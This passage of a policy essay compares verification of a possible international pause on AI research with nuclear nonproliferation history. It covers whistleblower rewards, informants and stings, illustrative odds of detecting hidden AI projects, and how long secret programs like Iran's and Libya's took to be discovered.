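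Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of uranium, but AI research leaves no such residue. Iran had two months to alter the Kalaye Electric workshop before inspectors took samples in 2003, and the samples still contained enriched uranium. With a day's notice, staff at an AI project would not have time to empty a hall of 100,000 chips, but they could easily wipe the files from a small cluster.

### Searches, informants and stings

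Scher's 2026 paper gives intelligence services a larger role. It lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, and he considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against hidden projects. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government caught breaking a treaty might pay no penalty, so the reward would have to come from somewhere else. The 2025 draft leaves payment out, noting that it might look like bribing citizens to betray their countries. The $1 million that the CIA paid the Tinners suggests that money can persuade even people who are profiting from a secret to reveal it.

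Intelligence services would also look for people likely to join a hidden project. They could watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals, intercept messages and talk to researchers' acquaintances. Both proposals include official interviews with researchers, whose own governments might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. Those governments would then also hear what the researchers said. Scher adds search warrants from an international judge, as well as lie detectors, which scientists have not established are reliable for screening.

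Khan's case suggests that identifying the people to watch is easier than acting on what they do. Dutch intelligence was watching Khan early in his time at FDO, and European services were watching many of his middlemen when they began selling to other countries. A list of AI researchers would also be of limited use unless somebody noticed when their work changed.

Recruited informants did better. By 2003 the CIA and MI6 knew enough about Libya's order for officials at Taranto to ask for particular containers, perhaps thanks to Urs Tinner, an informant in the network. But informants have to keep working to avoid suspicion, and Tinner reportedly helped digitize the network's centrifuge drawings. An informant in a hidden AI laboratory might have to help improve the model, so waiting for more information would risk advancing the project.

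Scher also suggests stings, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project or as customers for unregistered chips. In 1990 Iraq hesitated over Khan's genuine offer because it feared a sting. A reputation for stings can therefore disrupt real deals, at least for a while, although Iran bought from Khan anyway. Frequent stings could also discourage honest whistleblowers, who might suspect that the reporting channel was a trap.

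Scher acknowledges that governments could turn many of these tools on political opponents or legitimate researchers. He considers whistleblower programs among the least intrusive. They are also among the easiest to set up before a pause, when people do not yet have to choose between their country and a treaty.

### What nuclear inspectors owed to tips

The history of nuclear inspections supports this emphasis on human sources. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's older safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities, including those in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The agency had investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and none of those investigations began mainly through its normal inspection powers. It learned of the facilities in Iran, North Korea and Syria mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies,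 and in Iraq it was using special powers after the 1991 war.

Iran's Natanz plant may be a stronger example than it seems. An opposition group usually gets the credit for exposing it, but Baker finds it plausible that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it.

After Iraq, many countries accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure under these stronger rules, but they have had few tests, and a violation that stayed secret would not appear in the record. The rules still depend on tips that intelligence agencies share voluntarily. The 2025 draft would too, since it encourages countries to gather intelligence but does not require them to.

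Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI treaties, provided governments first develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets and start with a limited inspection system. But this optimism is about training on thousands of specialized chips, and doesn't necessarily extend to a few researchers with a small cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that it would be hard to detect well-hidden sites with good security using inspections, supplier records and satellite images.

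### How likely is it that somebody talks?

Even if each insider is unlikely to report a hidden project, the chance that at least one will do so grows with the number of insiders. Suppose a project has 200 insiders, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the true rate. If the insiders decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%. The chance of at least one report is therefore about 63%.

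Reports help only if somebody acts on them. If one report in four leads to action, each insider's chance of triggering action falls to 0.125% a year, and the project's yearly chance of detection falls to about 22%. The table applies the same assumptions to projects of other sizes.

| Insiders | At least one report in a year | Detected within a year | Detected within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
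| 20 | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 200 | 63% | 22% | 53% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 92% | over 99% |

The project with 20 insiders would probably stay hidden for decades. This matters because AI systems may take over much of AI research, which would let a government run a hidden project with fewer people. The AI systems would not report it to a whistleblower line unless someone had designed them to.

The assumption that insiders act independently is doubtful even for the larger projects. They have the same employer, hear the same justification and face the same punishment for reporting. Their managers probably chose them for loyalty. Suppose nobody would ever report in nine projects out of ten, while in the tenth each insider has a 5% chance of doing so each year. The average chance per insider is still 0.5%, but the chance that someone in a 200-person project reports it within a year drops from 63% to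 10%.

The responses to reports aren't independent either. Veerman warned FDO and its parent company several times, but the same people had the same reasons to ignore him each time. If all reports went to one office, there might be a one in four chance that it would act on every report and a three in four chance that it would ignore them all. The yearly chance of detection would then be about 16% instead of 22%. Several separate channels would help, as long as no single government controlled them all.

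### Would chips and power shorten a 16-year delay?

More than 16 years passed between Iran's first purchase from Khan's network and the seizure of Libya's centrifuge parts. Some other secret programs came to light much faster.

| Secret activity | Until foreign governments suspected it | Until the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's centrifuge purchases, from 1975 | About 1 year | About 3½ years |
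| Iran's centrifuge program, from 1987 | 4 or 5 years | 15 years |
| Libya's P-2 order, from 2000 | Months at most | About 3 years |
| North Korea's Kangson plant, from 2002 or earlier | Not public | At least 15 years |
| Russia's banned intermediate-range missile | Not public | About 5 years |

The Russian figure comes from Baker, who counts from the start of the missile's development to the American accusation. Pakistan and Libya had the two shortest delays. Pakistan was buying conspicuous equipment in Europe, and Libya ordered 10,000 machines from a network the CIA had already penetrated. Iran's program began with drawings, a few parts and three researchers, and stayed hidden much longer.

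A large AI project would resemble Libya's order because it would need a steady supply of power and tens of thousands of chips from very few manufacturers. Those needs would probably lead to earlier discovery if the project began buying after a pause had started, but a government that had set chips aside beforehand would not need to make suspicious purchases. A small research group would be more like Iran's three researchers, and chip records and power use would probably not expose it.

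Even a much shorter delay in detecting a secret AI project could be too long. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would double about 55 times in 16 and a half years, far too many for the trend to be a useful guide. But suppose a hidden project progressed at only a tenth of that speed, starting from a model that could complete 27-hour tasks half the time. It would reach 54-hour tasks after three years and roughly 1,200-hour tasks after 16 and a half. Governments would face a far smaller problem if they detected the project within three years, as with Libya, than if they detected it after 16.

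Evidence from chips and power use could help governments suspect a secret project sooner, but much of the delay over Iran came after suspicions arose. Western agencies suspected Pakistani help by the early 1990s, and governments did little about it for a decade. To prevent such delays, the 2025 draft requires a country to acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But these deadlines start only when a government makes a formal complaint, and a government that needs the other country's help may decide against complaining, as the United States often did with Pakistan in the 1980s.
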